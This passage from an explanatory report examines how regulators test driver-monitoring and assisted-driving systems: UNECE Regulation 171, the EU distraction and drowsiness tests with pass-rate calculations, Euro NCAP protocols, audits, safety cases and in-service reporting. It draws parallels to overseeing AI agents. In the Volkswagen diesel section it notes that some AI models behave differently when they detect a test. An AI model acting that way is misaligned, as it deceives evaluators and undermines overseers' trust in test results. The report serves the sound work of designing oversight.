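Regulation 171 avoids this jump by using five seconds at every speed above 10 km/h. It is therefore stricter than the ADDW rule in most town traffic and more lenient on faster roads.

### Who may start a manoeuvre

Warnings deal with drivers who have stopped supervising. UNECE also had to decide how much say an attentive driver should have before the car starts a manoeuvre, such as a lane change. Regulation 171 defines a manoeuvre as a change of course that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. A manoeuvre may begin in three ways.

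| Type of manoeuvre | The driver's part | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | Commands it, without a request from the system | The car does not start it |
| Driver-confirmed | Confirms a manoeuvre the system has proposed | The car does not start it |
| System-initiated | Receives notice, at least 3 seconds ahead where possible | The car goes ahead |

In every case, the system may start only if no disengagement warning is active and it detects neither a disengaged driver nor a risk of collision in the car's predicted path.

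The system may propose a manoeuvre only for a justifiable reason, and must give the driver enough time to answer. If the driver confirms, the system must check before acting that the reason still exists, that nothing is blocking the target lane, and that the lane is within the system's limits. Without the first check, a driver might approve a lane change while behind a slow lorry, and the car might carry it out after the lorry had left the road.

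UNECE also limits each confirmation to one manoeuvre. Several movements count as one manoeuvre if they follow each other without a significant gap and serve one immediate goal, such as changing lanes in order to turn at a junction. Separate turns along a navigation route do not count as one, so a driver can't approve a whole journey by confirming its first turn.

The system must be designed to follow national traffic rules when it starts a manoeuvre itself. If the driver commands the manoeuvre, the system only assists and does not guarantee that the manoeuvre is legal. The driver remains responsible in both cases, even for a manoeuvre that he did not request and had about three seconds to prevent.

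The three-second notice may be purely visual, and Regulation 171 treats a driver as attentive again after a look back of as little as 200 milliseconds. A driver could therefore look away for most of the notice, look up just before the car moves, and count as engaged when it does.

The same three arrangements exist for AI agents. A traveller can tell her agent to book a particular flight, the agent can propose a flight and wait for her answer, or it can announce that it will book one shortly unless she objects. If she is away from her screen, the first two arrangements do no harm, but under the third the agent buys a ticket she may not want. An agent that relies on her silence therefore needs some evidence that she saw the notice, and a notice period long enough for her to understand it. Three seconds may be enough for a driver to see why a car is about to overtake a lorry, but few people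 could check the fare conditions of an airline ticket in that time.

### What the amendments changed

The 2024 text defined system-initiated manoeuvres but left much of the space for their requirements empty, marked "Reserved". It did the same for hands-off driving. MLIT's *DCAS（縦・横方向の運行補助機能）について* (2025), a briefing from Japan's transport ministry, describes this first version as limited to hands-on assistance.

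The first set of changes, the 01 series of amendments, filled some of these gaps. According to MLIT, it covers hands-off lane keeping and lane changes on highways, as well as lane changes that the system starts while the driver's hands are on the wheel. The amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025), but MLIT planned to apply the requirements in Japan to new models from September 2029 and to models already in production from September 2031.

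The 02 series combines the two freedoms. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) explains that a car may start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it everywhere else, including in cities. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* reports that the UN body that votes on these rules adopted the series in June 2026. The six-month period for countries to object was still open at the start of December.

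UNECE tightened the time limit on hands-off driving in 2024, and a year later allowed some systems to skip the request to put hands back on the wheel. When a system skips it, the driver's eyes are the main remaining evidence of supervision, and a driver who notices a problem has to reach for the wheel before steering.

The 02 series tightens driver monitoring in return, but ETSC doubts this is enough. Mütze objects to asking a person to monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second.

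Hands-off driving may also spread to more roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) summarises a proposal from April to let systems omit hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. A proposed definition of these roads, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, excludes roads with intersections, rail crossings or marked pedestrian crossings at street level.

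The Dutch approval already lets Tesla drivers take their hands off the wheel in places where the 02 series amendments would require them to hold it. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned in April that the EU could open cities and rural roads to hands-off driving based on this one national approval.

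## How a type-approval test decides whether a monitoring system passes

Regulators can enforce a time limit only once they have decided who sits in the car for the test, where that person looks, and how many missed warnings make a failure. For the EU's distraction warning, ADDW, the European Commission split the work between the technical service, which runs a short in-car test called a spot check, and the manufacturer, which supplies evidence from its own trials with drivers. The spot check has an exact pass rule, so anyone can calculate how well a system must perform to pass.

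### The spot check for distraction warnings

The check needs at least one test driver, whose eyes must be within 100 millimetres forwards or backwards, and 50 millimetres up or down, from the ocular reference point used for the gaze areas. The service may use a test track or simulate the driving.

The driver looks at points in up to 14 zones of the cabin. These are the driver's left knee, right knee and lap, the passenger's footwell and seat, the glove box, the air vents to the left and right of the driver, the instrument cluster, the steering wheel if it has buttons, the gear shifter, the heating controls, the infotainment display and the centre console. The service tests each point once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h, to cover both of the rule's time limits. A car with all 14 zones therefore needs 28 measurements.

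Suppose the service is testing whether the system notices a driver looking at the gear shifter at 60 km/h. The driver watches the road until the system has rated her as not distracted for at least 15 seconds (a minute at the start of the series). She then looks down at the shifter and keeps looking. If the system warns her with a sound or vibration within four seconds, it passes this measurement. Otherwise she keeps looking until the warning is at least three seconds overdue, and the service records a false negative, or miss. At 30 km/h the system would have 6.5 seconds. Both figures add half a second for measurement error to the legal limits of 3.5 and 6 seconds.

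After a miss, the service repeats the measurement up to twice. The driver has to do something different each time, such as reaching for the shifter instead of only looking at it, and the service may also use a different driver. The measurement counts as a fail only if the system also misses in both repeats, and one failed measurement is enough to fail the system.

The 28 measurements and the attentive periods between them would take only about ten minutes in total, even if every warning came at the last permitted moment. Systems affected by daylight need testing in both day and night conditions.

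### What a pass says about the detection rate

The Commission does not state what share of long looks a system has to catch, but the pass rule implies a rough answer. Suppose a system catches a share *p* of them and each attempt is independent. It misses three times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)³, so it passes all *n* measurements with probability (1 − (1 − *p*)³)ⁿ.

A system that catches 70% of long looks has a 2.7% chance of missing three in a row (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Its chance of passing each measurement is therefore 97.3%, and its chance of passing all 28 is about 46% (0.973²⁸).

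| Share of long looks the system catches | Chance of passing 28 measurements without re-tests | Chance of passing with up to two re-tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost none | 2% |
| 70% | Almost none | 46% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 80% |
| 90% | 5% | 97% |
| 95% | 24% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 75% | Almost certain |

The middle column shows why the Commission needed re-tests. Without them, a system that caught 99 looks out of 100 would still fail one check in four. Some apparent misses also happen because the test driver blinks or lets their eyes drift, and the Commission describes the re-tests as a filter for this imperfect human behaviour.

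With re-tests, a system that misses half of all long looks nearly always fails the check, and one that catches nine in ten nearly always passes. For systems in between, the result depends a good deal on luck. An inspector who sees a pass can be fairly confident that the system catches more than half of long looks under the test conditions, but can't tell whether it catches 75% or 95% of them.

The chance of passing also depends on the number of measurements. A miss can occur only at a point in Area 3, the low part of the cabin where a long look must trigger a warning. If only seven of the zones lie in Area 3, 14 measurements count, and the 70% system's chance of passing rises to 68%. If the service repeats all 28 measurements in the dark, the system's chance falls to 22%.

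A regulator could make the check better at separating strong systems from weak ones without adding any measurements. Under the present rule, the number of points that needed a re-test doesn't matter, so a system that misses ten of 28 at the first attempt can still pass. If the rule also failed any system with more than five first-attempt misses, the 70% system would pass only about 7% of the time, while the 90% system would still pass 92% of the time.

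### When misses are not independent

Real systems miss more often in some situations than in others. A camera behind the steering wheel may fail to detect the eyes whenever the driver looks at a particular spot, or may work poorly with a particular driver's face. Two systems with the same average detection rate can therefore produce very different results.

A system that detects every look except those at the driver's left knee averages 93% across 14 zones, better than the 90% system in the table. It still fails every time, because re-testing a blind spot produces the same miss, unless the blind spot depends on posture, in which case the requirement to vary the driver's action may let it pass. The check is therefore very good at finding blind spots that don't depend on posture.

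The test is much worse at finding drivers the system does not work for. Suppose a system works perfectly for seven drivers in ten and not at all for the other three. Its average is 70% again, but with one randomly chosen driver it passes 70% of the time instead of 46%. If the service used a new driver for each re-test, the system would fail only if it did not work for any of the three drivers, so it would pass 97% of the time. Changing drivers would make the test easier to pass rather than more thorough, because the rule lets a success with one driver cancel a miss with another.

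The Commission also limits which faces are tested. By default, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair other than eyebrows, though the manufacturer may choose to allow any of these. Under the default conditions, a system that cannot monitor three in ten drivers will still pass every time if those drivers are the ones with glasses or beards.

### What the manufacturer decides

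The manufacturer proposes the exact location of the gaze points. This is partly unavoidable, since cabins differ and somebody has to say where the "centre console" is in a given car, but it means the manufacturer knows before the test exactly where the driver will look. The authority may decide the order of the points. The manufacturer may also list activities that the system will not treat as distraction in the test. If another system in the car gives a sound or vibration linked in time to such an activity, the service may change a miss to "not applicable".

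Like the rule itself, the check covers only single, uninterrupted looks.

The largest omission is false alarms. The rules require systems to minimise them but set no maximum and give no way of counting them. The only check on oversensitivity is the attentive period before each measurement, because if a system constantly rated an attentive driver as distracted, the measurement could never begin. This check is easy to pass. A system that gave a false alarm every ten minutes on average would give none in a given 15-second period about 98% of the time, and the procedure has no penalty for when one occurs.

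This omission also affects detection. A maker can nearly always raise the detection rate by making a system more sensitive, but this produces more false alarms. A test that counts only misses does not penalize those false alarms, and drivers have to put up with them later. Carmakers' fear of annoying drivers works against this, but then the market, rather than the test, sets the balance between misses and false alarms. Similarly, if a test of human supervisors counted only the faulty AI actions they stopped, a supervisor who rejected every action would get full marks.

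Laxton and colleagues, who drafted the test for the Commission, acknowledged that little systematic research existed on how valid and reliable these systems were, and that manufacturers had little experience with them on the market. They therefore could not propose a test for approval authorities that covered a wide enough variety of people, and settled for a check of basic function in a normal situation. They also considered where to test, because observing ordinary driving gives the most accurate data but testers cannot safely ask a driver to act distracted in traffic.

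The manufacturer's own trials are supposed to cover the variety that the spot check lacks. Before the check, the manufacturer must hand over results from repeated tests with human drivers and report how many took part, who they were, and the criteria for including or excluding people. The results should show that the system works, within its declared limits, for a representative part of the EU's driving population. The manufacturer must also describe how repeatable the tests were and show that the system works in all weather and lighting conditions except those declared as limitations. If the manufacturer used a simulator, it must compare the simulator's data with data from a real car and analyse whether the simulator results apply to real cars.

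The European Commission sets no minimum number of participants and no detection rate for these trials. Two manufacturers could submit files of very different quality and both comply, so much depends on how closely the technical service examines them. Deans and colleagues reported in 2025 that camera systems had improved greatly over the previous two or three years, but that making them work for all drivers was still difficult, and the spot check is least able to find this weakness.

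### Trials with sleepy drivers

A test driver can't become drowsy on request the way they can look at a gear shifter. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which covers drowsiness warning (DDAW) systems, therefore relies on trials with people who are really getting tired. These systems usually infer drowsiness from steering or lane position. The Commission concluded that neither a set of defined tests nor a machine imitating a human driver could test them fully.

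The manufacturer runs the trials, in a simulator or on the road. Road trials must have a safety backup, such as a second driver with a second set of pedals. If the backup has to intervene, the participant may not drive any further in the trial.

Participants rate their own sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1, "extremely alert", to 9, "very sleepy, great effort to keep awake ...". The system must warn by level 8 (sleepy, with some effort to stay awake) and may warn at level 7 (sleepy, but with no effort to stay awake). After reaching level 6, participants give a new rating about every five minutes, and each rating covers the five minutes before it. The Commission recommends muting the system's warning during the trial, because it might wake participants up before their next rating.

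A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. The absence of a warning is harder to judge, because a single high rating may be a mistake. When a rating rises to 8 or more without a warning, how that case is counted depends on the next rating.

| Successive ratings, with no warning | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 7, 8, 8 | A miss |
| 7, 8, 7 | No miss, but the maker must document an outlier |
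| 7, 8, 6 | The maker excludes the data, because the ratings are probably unreliable |

If the maker stops the trial right after the first 8, that also counts as a miss, so the maker can't avoid misses by ending trials early.

These rules slightly favour the system because they credit it for warning at level 7 but do not penalise it for failing to warn at that level.

Each participant's sensitivity is the share of their drowsy episodes in which the system warned them. The trial needs at least ten participants who each had at least one correct warning or one miss, and none of them may have helped develop the system. The manufacturer may draw them from a larger trial but may not leave out anyone who produced a valid result.

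To pass, a system must then have either an average sensitivity across participants above 40% or a 90% confidence interval whose lower end is above 20%. The Commission says the second criterion means that, statistically, 95% of participants have a sensitivity above 20%. It prefers this criterion because it rewards systems that work about equally well for everyone, but leaves the choice to the maker. For trials on an open road, the two thresholds drop to 35% and 17.5%. They rise by 5 and 2.5 percentage points if ratings are more than 15 minutes apart.

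A system that stays silent in more than half of all drowsy episodes can therefore meet the requirement. The Commission justified the low figure by saying that the technology was immature and that drowsiness affects people differently. A buyer or critic can at least see from the figure how little the law demands, which they cannot do with the ADDW rule.

Ten people is a small sample for such a criterion. Suppose each participant has one drowsy episode in a simulator. The system must warn at least five of them for the average to exceed 40%. A system with a true detection rate of 30% would warn five or more about 15% of the time, and one with a rate of 60% would warn too few about 17% of the time. On an open road, where four warnings out of ten are enough, the 30% system would pass about 35% of the time.

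The maker can replace the self-ratings with other measurements, such as brain activity, the percentage of time the eyelids are closed, or video that at least three sleep experts rate separately. The maker then has to show that its threshold corresponds to the one on the Karolinska scale. The option is sensible because people may misjudge their own sleepiness, especially when they are very sleepy.

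The technical service checks the maker's method and figures rather than repeating the whole trial. It looks for statistical anomalies, such as a large number of outliers, and may ask for the raw data of test drives it selects, including data the maker left out. It also runs at least one test protocol, written by the maker, in which the system is supposed to give a warning. If there is no warning, the service may repeat the test up to twice, and it must analyse the cause of any failed run. The approval certificate records a code for the protocol so that market-surveillance authorities can request the protocol later.

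Like the distraction rule, the drowsiness rule sets no numerical limit on false alarms. The Commission defines false positives among its performance measures, but neither pass criterion uses them. A system that gave a warning every five minutes, whatever the driver's condition, would have a sensitivity of 100%. The technical service would presumably object, since the rule also requires "accurate, robust and scientifically valid" monitoring, but it would have to rely on judgement.

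Both procedures test whether the car detects the driver's state, but not whether the warning helps. The ADDW test driver looks back at the road because the measurement is over, and the DDAW participant may never hear the warning.

### Euro NCAP's tests above the legal minimum

Euro NCAP has a more demanding test for its safety ratings. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes the rating as voluntary, so a car can score nothing for driver monitoring and still be legal to sell. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) now gives up to 25 points for driver monitoring. According to Auto Express, drowsiness and distraction alerts were worth two points under the previous scheme.

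The protocol classifies glances by how the driver moves. In an "owl" movement the driver turns the head and the eyes follow, while in a "lizard" movement only the eyes move. Body leans, such as reaching into the passenger's footwell, are a separate type. For long glances, a system earns the points for a movement type only if it covers every location listed for that type.

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) sets out how laboratories check these claims. It differs from the ADDW spot check in several ways.

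| | ADDW spot check | Euro NCAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the driver looks | Points the maker proposes, all of which the service tests | Locations from a fixed list, at least half of them chosen at random for each movement type |
| Warning due after a long look | 3.5 s or 6 s, depending on speed | 3 to 4 s, from 20 km/h |
| Tolerance for a long look | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |
| Test driver's face | Bare, unless the maker allows more | One accessory chosen at random: cap, brimless hat, dark sunglasses or face mask |
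| Repeated short glances | No test | 10 s of looking away in total within 30 s, or another strategy the maker describes |
| Result | Pass or fail | Points for each ability |

Euro NCAP randomly chooses half the locations when it checks the maker's claims about glances unrelated to driving. This check has an even chance of missing a single blind spot, which the ADDW check would find. But the maker has to prepare for every location because it doesn't know in advance which half Euro NCAP will choose. A Euro NCAP representative told Auto Express that "everyone knows" the formula for five stars, and that the programme would now vary its tests of assistance systems to see how sensitive the systems are to changes.

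Euro NCAP is also more specific about the drivers a system must work for. They range from about 16 to 80 years old and from small women to large men, with all skin types and eyelid openings between 6 and 12 millimetres. The system must also cope with clear glasses, face masks, and beards more than 15 centimetres long. Where the camera may be unable to see, as with very dark sunglasses or a hat, the system can stop working but must tell the driver within ten seconds. The laboratory tests use one driver in a randomly chosen hat, which covers only a sample of this range. The maker has to demonstrate the full range in a dossier that reaches Euro NCAP at least two months before the tests.

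Phones have their own category, and the harder level includes a phone held up so that the driver sees it against the windscreen, but outside the central part of their view.

When a distraction is unrelated to driving, a warning earns at most half of the points. The rest are for making the car's safety systems more sensitive while the driver looks away, for example by triggering the forward-collision warning or automatic brakes at least 0.2 seconds earlier. For looks at the mirrors or instruments, all the points are for this added sensitivity. This avoids the dispute over false alarms. If the system wrongly classifies the driver as distracted, she may never notice, because the only effect is that the car is ready to react slightly sooner.

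Repeat tests of this added sensitivity are stricter than ADDW re-tests. If the car fails a check, the manufacturer must convincingly justify a repeat and pay for two more runs, and the car must pass both. If runs are independent and repeats are always granted, a function that works 70% of the time passes such a check about 85% of the time. It would pass 97% of the time under the ADDW rule, which requires only one success in three runs.

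Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) also gives figures for detection and false alarms, though Euro NCAP does not enforce them. The indicative detection rates are 80% for most long looks, 60% for repeated glances and phone use, and 40% for drowsiness, which is also the DDAW rule's basic threshold. The indicative limit on false alarms is 0.05 per hour, or one in 20 hours of driving, for each of the three kinds of distraction. The hypothetical system above, with a false alarm every ten minutes, would produce 120 times that many and could still pass the ADDW spot check.

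Measuring such a low rate takes far more driving than a ten-minute spot check. The guidance suggests at least 30 hours by day and 30 by night, with people driving normally. If false alerts occur independently and at a steady rate, 60 hours without one is just enough for a maker to claim, with 95% confidence, that its system produces fewer than 0.05 per hour. If even one occurred, the maker would need more hours of driving to support the same claim.

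Euro NCAP's draft *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2024) required makers to show that their detection rates met set thresholds before they could score. The 2026 version requires them only to report the rates. Euro NCAP can also act on false alarms through a drive on public roads, during which the test driver notes every irrelevant warning, such as a distraction alert while she is looking at the road. If the system is likely to seriously annoy drivers, Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw its points. It has not said how many irrelevant warnings that would take.

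## Audits, safety cases and reporting for what a test cannot show

Driving produces more situations than anyone can stage on a test track. Five kinds of road, five kinds of weather, four levels of light, ten speeds and ten kinds of obstacle already make 10,000 combinations. UNECE's Regulation 171 therefore combines tests with reports from cars in use and an audit of the manufacturer's work. It also words each requirement according to how an authority can check it.

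### What the wording lets an authority refuse

Regulation 171 uses three verb forms for its requirements, and the form used determines what happens when a car falls short. The table shows this for three clauses.

| Requirement | Wording | When the authority can refuse approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the driver to look at the road after five seconds of looking away | "Shall" | The warning comes late |
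| Determine the speed limit for the car's lane | "Shall aim to" | The system gets a limit wrong, and the manufacturer cannot justify this |
| Ensure that the driver remains engaged | "Shall be designed to" | The design is inadequate, and the manufacturer cannot justify this |

A late warning counts as a failure whatever the explanation. For the other two clauses, UNECE lets the manufacturer explain why the system did not meet the requirement and how it still remains free from "unreasonable risk". That term means a higher overall risk than in a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. If snow covers a speed sign, for example, the manufacturer might argue that any driver could have missed it and that the driver can still slow the car down. The manufacturer has to convince the authority, which has to judge whether the argument is good enough.

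For the clause on engagement, the manufacturer must supply evidence that its monitoring and warnings are effective. UNECE does not specify what kind of evidence or how much. An authority can easily refuse a manufacturer with no evidence, but would find it harder to refuse one with a weak study.

A clause can include a number and still not be strict. During a lane change, the system must "be designed to" avoid adding more than 1.5 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration. If a car exceeds this figure in a test, the manufacturer must explain why to the authority. The limit on jerk in the same clause uses "shall", so exceeding it is a failure. But even "shall" does not always require a particular result. Manufacturers "shall implement strategies" against repeated short glances, so an authority can refuse a car that has no strategy but has little basis for objecting to a poor one.

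### Auditing the manufacturer's work

The audit begins with a file in which the manufacturer describes what the system senses, what it controls, what its limits are and how it stays safe when something breaks. The manufacturer may keep the detailed hazard analysis in-house for confidentiality, but the authority can inspect it, for instance at the company's engineering site. The file and the analysis must remain available for at least ten years after production ends.

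The authority then checks whether the manufacturer has considered the right hazards. These include faulty parts, cyber-attacks, foreseeable misuse by the driver, and a system that misunderstands its surroundings even though it has no fault. A search for broken components would not reveal that last hazard. The assessor chooses particular hazards and faults and traces how the manufacturer dealt with each. The explanation must be "understandable, logical", and the manufacturer must have carried out a suitable validation plan.

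Next, the authority compares the file with the car. It tests some of the declared functions, usually with the manufacturer's own procedures, and simulates a failure in at least one unit. An assessor might cut the signal from the driver-monitoring camera and see whether the car reacts as the file describes. UNECE excludes checks of several simultaneous failures, so the authority relies on the manufacturer's analysis for those.

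The audit also covers the manufacturer itself. The manufacturer must show that it has and follows a safety management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to manage safety from design to daily use. It must also show that independent internal auditors check this system periodically and that its suppliers have suitable systems of their own.

### Tests on the track and the road

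For the track tests, the manufacturer first declares what the car can do, such as the highest speed at which it can avoid a stationary vehicle without the driver's help. The authority uses this declaration to set the test conditions, and either carries out the tests or watches them.

Each basic test needs two successful runs. If one of the first two fails, the authority allows a third. A system that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run therefore passes with probability *p*² + 2*p*²(1 − *p*). One that works 70% of the time passes a given test 78% of the time, compared with 97% under the ADDW re-test rule.

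The manufacturer must also supply evidence that the system shows each declared ability in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. A system that only just reached 90% in each of ten scenarios would pass all ten basic tests about 75% of the time. A cautious manufacturer can improve its odds by declaring a lower speed, so the tests largely check whether the declaration is true.

The authority then varies the conditions. In one basic test, the car ahead leaves the lane, revealing a stationary vehicle that it would have hit three seconds later. The extended version may use another type of vehicle or leave less time. The system may perform less well in some variations, but it must not "unreasonably" change its control strategy.

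For tests on public roads, the authority chooses the route and the time of day, and includes difficult places such as tight curves. It may request logs of any data the system used or generated. UNECE recommends doing the road tests last, after the audit and the track tests.

Regulation 171 has no fixed test for driver monitoring comparable to the ADDW spot check. The authority must verify that the monitoring and warnings work, but it agrees on the scenarios with the manufacturer. UNECE doesn't specify gaze points, the number of drivers or how many misses are permitted, so two authorities could test the strict five-second limit quite differently.

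### Reports from cars in use

The third part of the assessment, in-service monitoring, requires the manufacturer to collect and report safety data once customers are using the car. Under Regulation 171, it focuses on the "safety-critical occurrence", a collision in which someone needed medical assistance or the car's airbags or certain other protective devices were triggered. The manufacturer must report such a collision if the assistance system was on at the time or had been on within the previous five seconds. Without the five-second window, the figures would omit collisions in which the system switched itself off just before impact.

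| Report | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| First notice of a safety-critical occurrence | "As soon as practical" | May be limited to basics such as place, time and type of accident |
| Result of the investigation | "As soon as possible" | Whether the system was involved and, if it was a likely cause, any planned changes to its design |
| Periodic report | At least once a year | Figures on the whole fleet |

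If a design needs correcting, the authority informs its counterparts in the other countries. The regulation times a driver's glance to the second, but its only numerical reporting deadline is the yearly one, so the manufacturer has no fixed number of days to report an injury.

The periodic report must contain:

- the number of safety-critical occurrences known to the manufacturer
- the number of cars with the system, and the distance driven while it was assisting or ready to assist
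- the number of automatic stops after a driver failed to respond
- the number of times the system switched itself off, divided into failures, exceeded limits and other causes
- the share of the assisted distance driven with a set speed above the limit the system had detected

The manufacturer must also give separate figures for the periods before and after any significant change to the system. An authority can then calculate, say, the number of automatic stops per million kilometres and see whether it rose after an update.

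Automatic stops are the only direct measure of supervision on the list, and they occur only when supervision has broken down completely. The manufacturer does not have to report how often drivers received warnings, how long they looked away or how often they prevented a crash. Suppose two models each have one automatic stop per million kilometres, but drivers of one get a warning every 1,000 kilometres and drivers of the other get one every ten. The required figures would show no difference in how well the two groups supervise. An authority can arrange with the manufacturer to receive more data, but it has to know what to ask for.

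Serious crashes are also rare, so a problem may take a long time to appear in the figures. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented a study in October 2026 of earlier signs of danger for automated driving, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. An indicator based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rate a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An indicator based on the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Someone monitoring the supervision of AI agents could similarly count harmful actions that an overseer stopped at the last moment, rather than waiting for harm to occur.

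### Tying approval to a software version

A manufacturer can change a car's behaviour with a software update, so an approval has to identify the software it covers. Under UNECE Regulation 171, a code called the R171SWIN identifies the software relevant to the approval. The approval form records the code and how to read it from the car. If the car doesn't store the code, the manufacturer must declare which software versions belong to which approval.

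The manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification to the approved type. The authority can then extend the approval, demand more tests first, or decide that the car needs a new approval. The manufacturer must also comply with UN Regulation 156, which covers how companies manage software updates.

UNECE defines a type by its "essential aspects", including the system's characteristics and design, so someone has to judge whether an update changes one of them. The manufacturer usually judges this first, since it knows about the update before the authority does. For an AI agent, the equivalent code would have to cover more than the underlying model, because new instructions or access to another tool can also change what the agent does.

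### The diesel cars that recognised the test

A manufacturer that knows exactly how a product will be tested can build it to behave well only during the test. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers and follows a prescribed pattern of speeds, while its steering wheel hardly moves. The software ran the emission controls fully when it detected these conditions and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

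US and EU law had already banned such software, but the approval test could not reveal it. Repeating the test in the laboratory would only have produced more good results. By 2014, researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads.

The ADDW spot check would also be easy to recognise, because the driver repeatedly watches the road for 15 seconds and then stares at a knee, which ordinary drivers don't do. A dishonest manufacturer could make the system more sensitive whenever it detected this pattern, much as some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. Regulation 171 makes this harder because the authority varies the track tests and chooses the road route, but the manufacturer still knows which car the authority will drive.

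The EU responded to the scandal by requiring new car types, from 2017, to pass emissions tests on ordinary roads as well as in the laboratory. From September 2020, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 also strengthened checks on vehicles already on sale. Each member state must now test at least one vehicle a year for every 40,000 newly registered, and never fewer than five. A fifth of these tests must concern emissions. The European Commission can also test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

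These checks cover more than emissions, so a surveillance authority could take an ordinary car from a dealer and test its distraction warning with drivers and gaze points that the manufacturer did not choose. Fifty vehicles out of two million is a tiny sample for finding occasional defects, but one car may be enough to expose software that the manufacturer installed in all of them.

### The 2026 regulation on automated driving

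UNECE relies even less on fixed tests for cars that drive themselves. Its vehicle forum adopted draft Regulation 185 for these cars in June 2026. The regulation does not cover assisted driving (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*), so Regulation 171 still governs cars that a driver must supervise.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The forum adopted a parallel text for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft of that text, found no quantitative performance requirements. One provision instead says that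 the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision".

A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence intended to show that a system is free from unreasonable risk. Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars. One part of its safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the shuttle will not hit a pedestrian who steps out ten metres ahead.
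- **Argument:** the shuttle reacts within half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it stops within about six metres.
- **Evidence:** the company has measured reaction times and braking distances on a track, and has driving logs which show that the shuttle stays below 20 km/h.

An assessor can challenge each part of the argument. The company may have measured the reaction time only with adults in daylight, or the braking distance only on a dry road. The argument also fails if a pedestrian steps out four metres ahead, because the shuttle would still hit them. The company would have to reduce the speed further, or argue that such cases are rare enough and the impacts mild enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

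Field reports can show that part of the safety case was wrong. If people on this street step out at four metres far more often than the company assumed, it has to revise the case. But people can disagree about whether a reported collision counts as a failure. The regulation's list of reportable occurrences gave a collision as an example of a failure to meet the requirements. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would delete the example, because some collisions are unavoidable or are not the automated vehicle's fault. That is reasonable, but someone would then have to decide who or what caused each collision before counting it as a failure.

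### Skill and access

An audit or a safety case can cover situations that no test includes and hazards that nobody knew about when regulators wrote the rules. In its automated-driving rules, published on EUR-Lex, the European Commission cites the complexity of the systems as its reason for requiring documentation as well as tests. But the result of an audit or a safety case depends much more on the assessor. It is possible to calculate how often a system must catch long looks to pass the ADDW spot check, but not how to pass a requirement that an explanation be "understandable, logical".

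A skilled assessor might ask whether the shuttle company had tested on wet roads, while a less experienced one might accept the same file without asking. UNECE is trying to reduce such differences. GlobalAutoRegs lists a November 2026 guidance document meant to get manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies to apply the automated-driving rules in the same way. It also reports that participants in a separate discussion on replacing physical tests with simulations have not yet agreed what qualifications authorities and technical services need.

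Where a manufacturer uses simulations, UNECE recommends in Regulation 171 that assessors not substitute their own judgement of the staff's expertise for the manufacturer's. This may prevent minor disputes about qualifications, but an authority that follows this advice defers to the company on a question that affects how far it can trust the results.

In its comments on draft rules for automated driving, ETSC objected to relying on audits alone. It argued that if a car will cross borders, an authority should check on the road that the car notices the border and follows the other country's traffic rules. This seems right, because the behaviour is easy to observe and a file can only describe what the manufacturer expects. An authority can't drive every road in every country, but it can test a few claims from the file, chosen without warning. The same method would suit a provider's claim that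 people can stop its AI agent in time. The assessor could pick the harmful actions and see whether the overseers catch them.

If an automated driving system is hard to understand, an assessor could have all the manufacturer's documents and logs and still not know why a car failed to brake. In October 2026, Japan asked the experts working on automated driving to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan is concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

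## Evidence on whether driver monitoring keeps drivers supervising

A car can pass all of these tests and audits and still have a driver who isn't supervising it. The rules are based on the assumptions that the system detects inattention in ordinary traffic, that its warnings bring the driver's attention back, and that this reduces crashes. Researchers have studied detection and warnings, mostly in small trials, but they have very little evidence about the effect on crashes.

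### How drivers behave when the car assists

The UK government commissioned a review of the research to inform its policy on DCAS. The review, *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Department for Transport, 2026), covers 59 studies of Level 2 systems, selected from 6,210 search results. Thirty of the studies observed real driving, 21 used simulators and eight were surveys. Only one took place in the UK.

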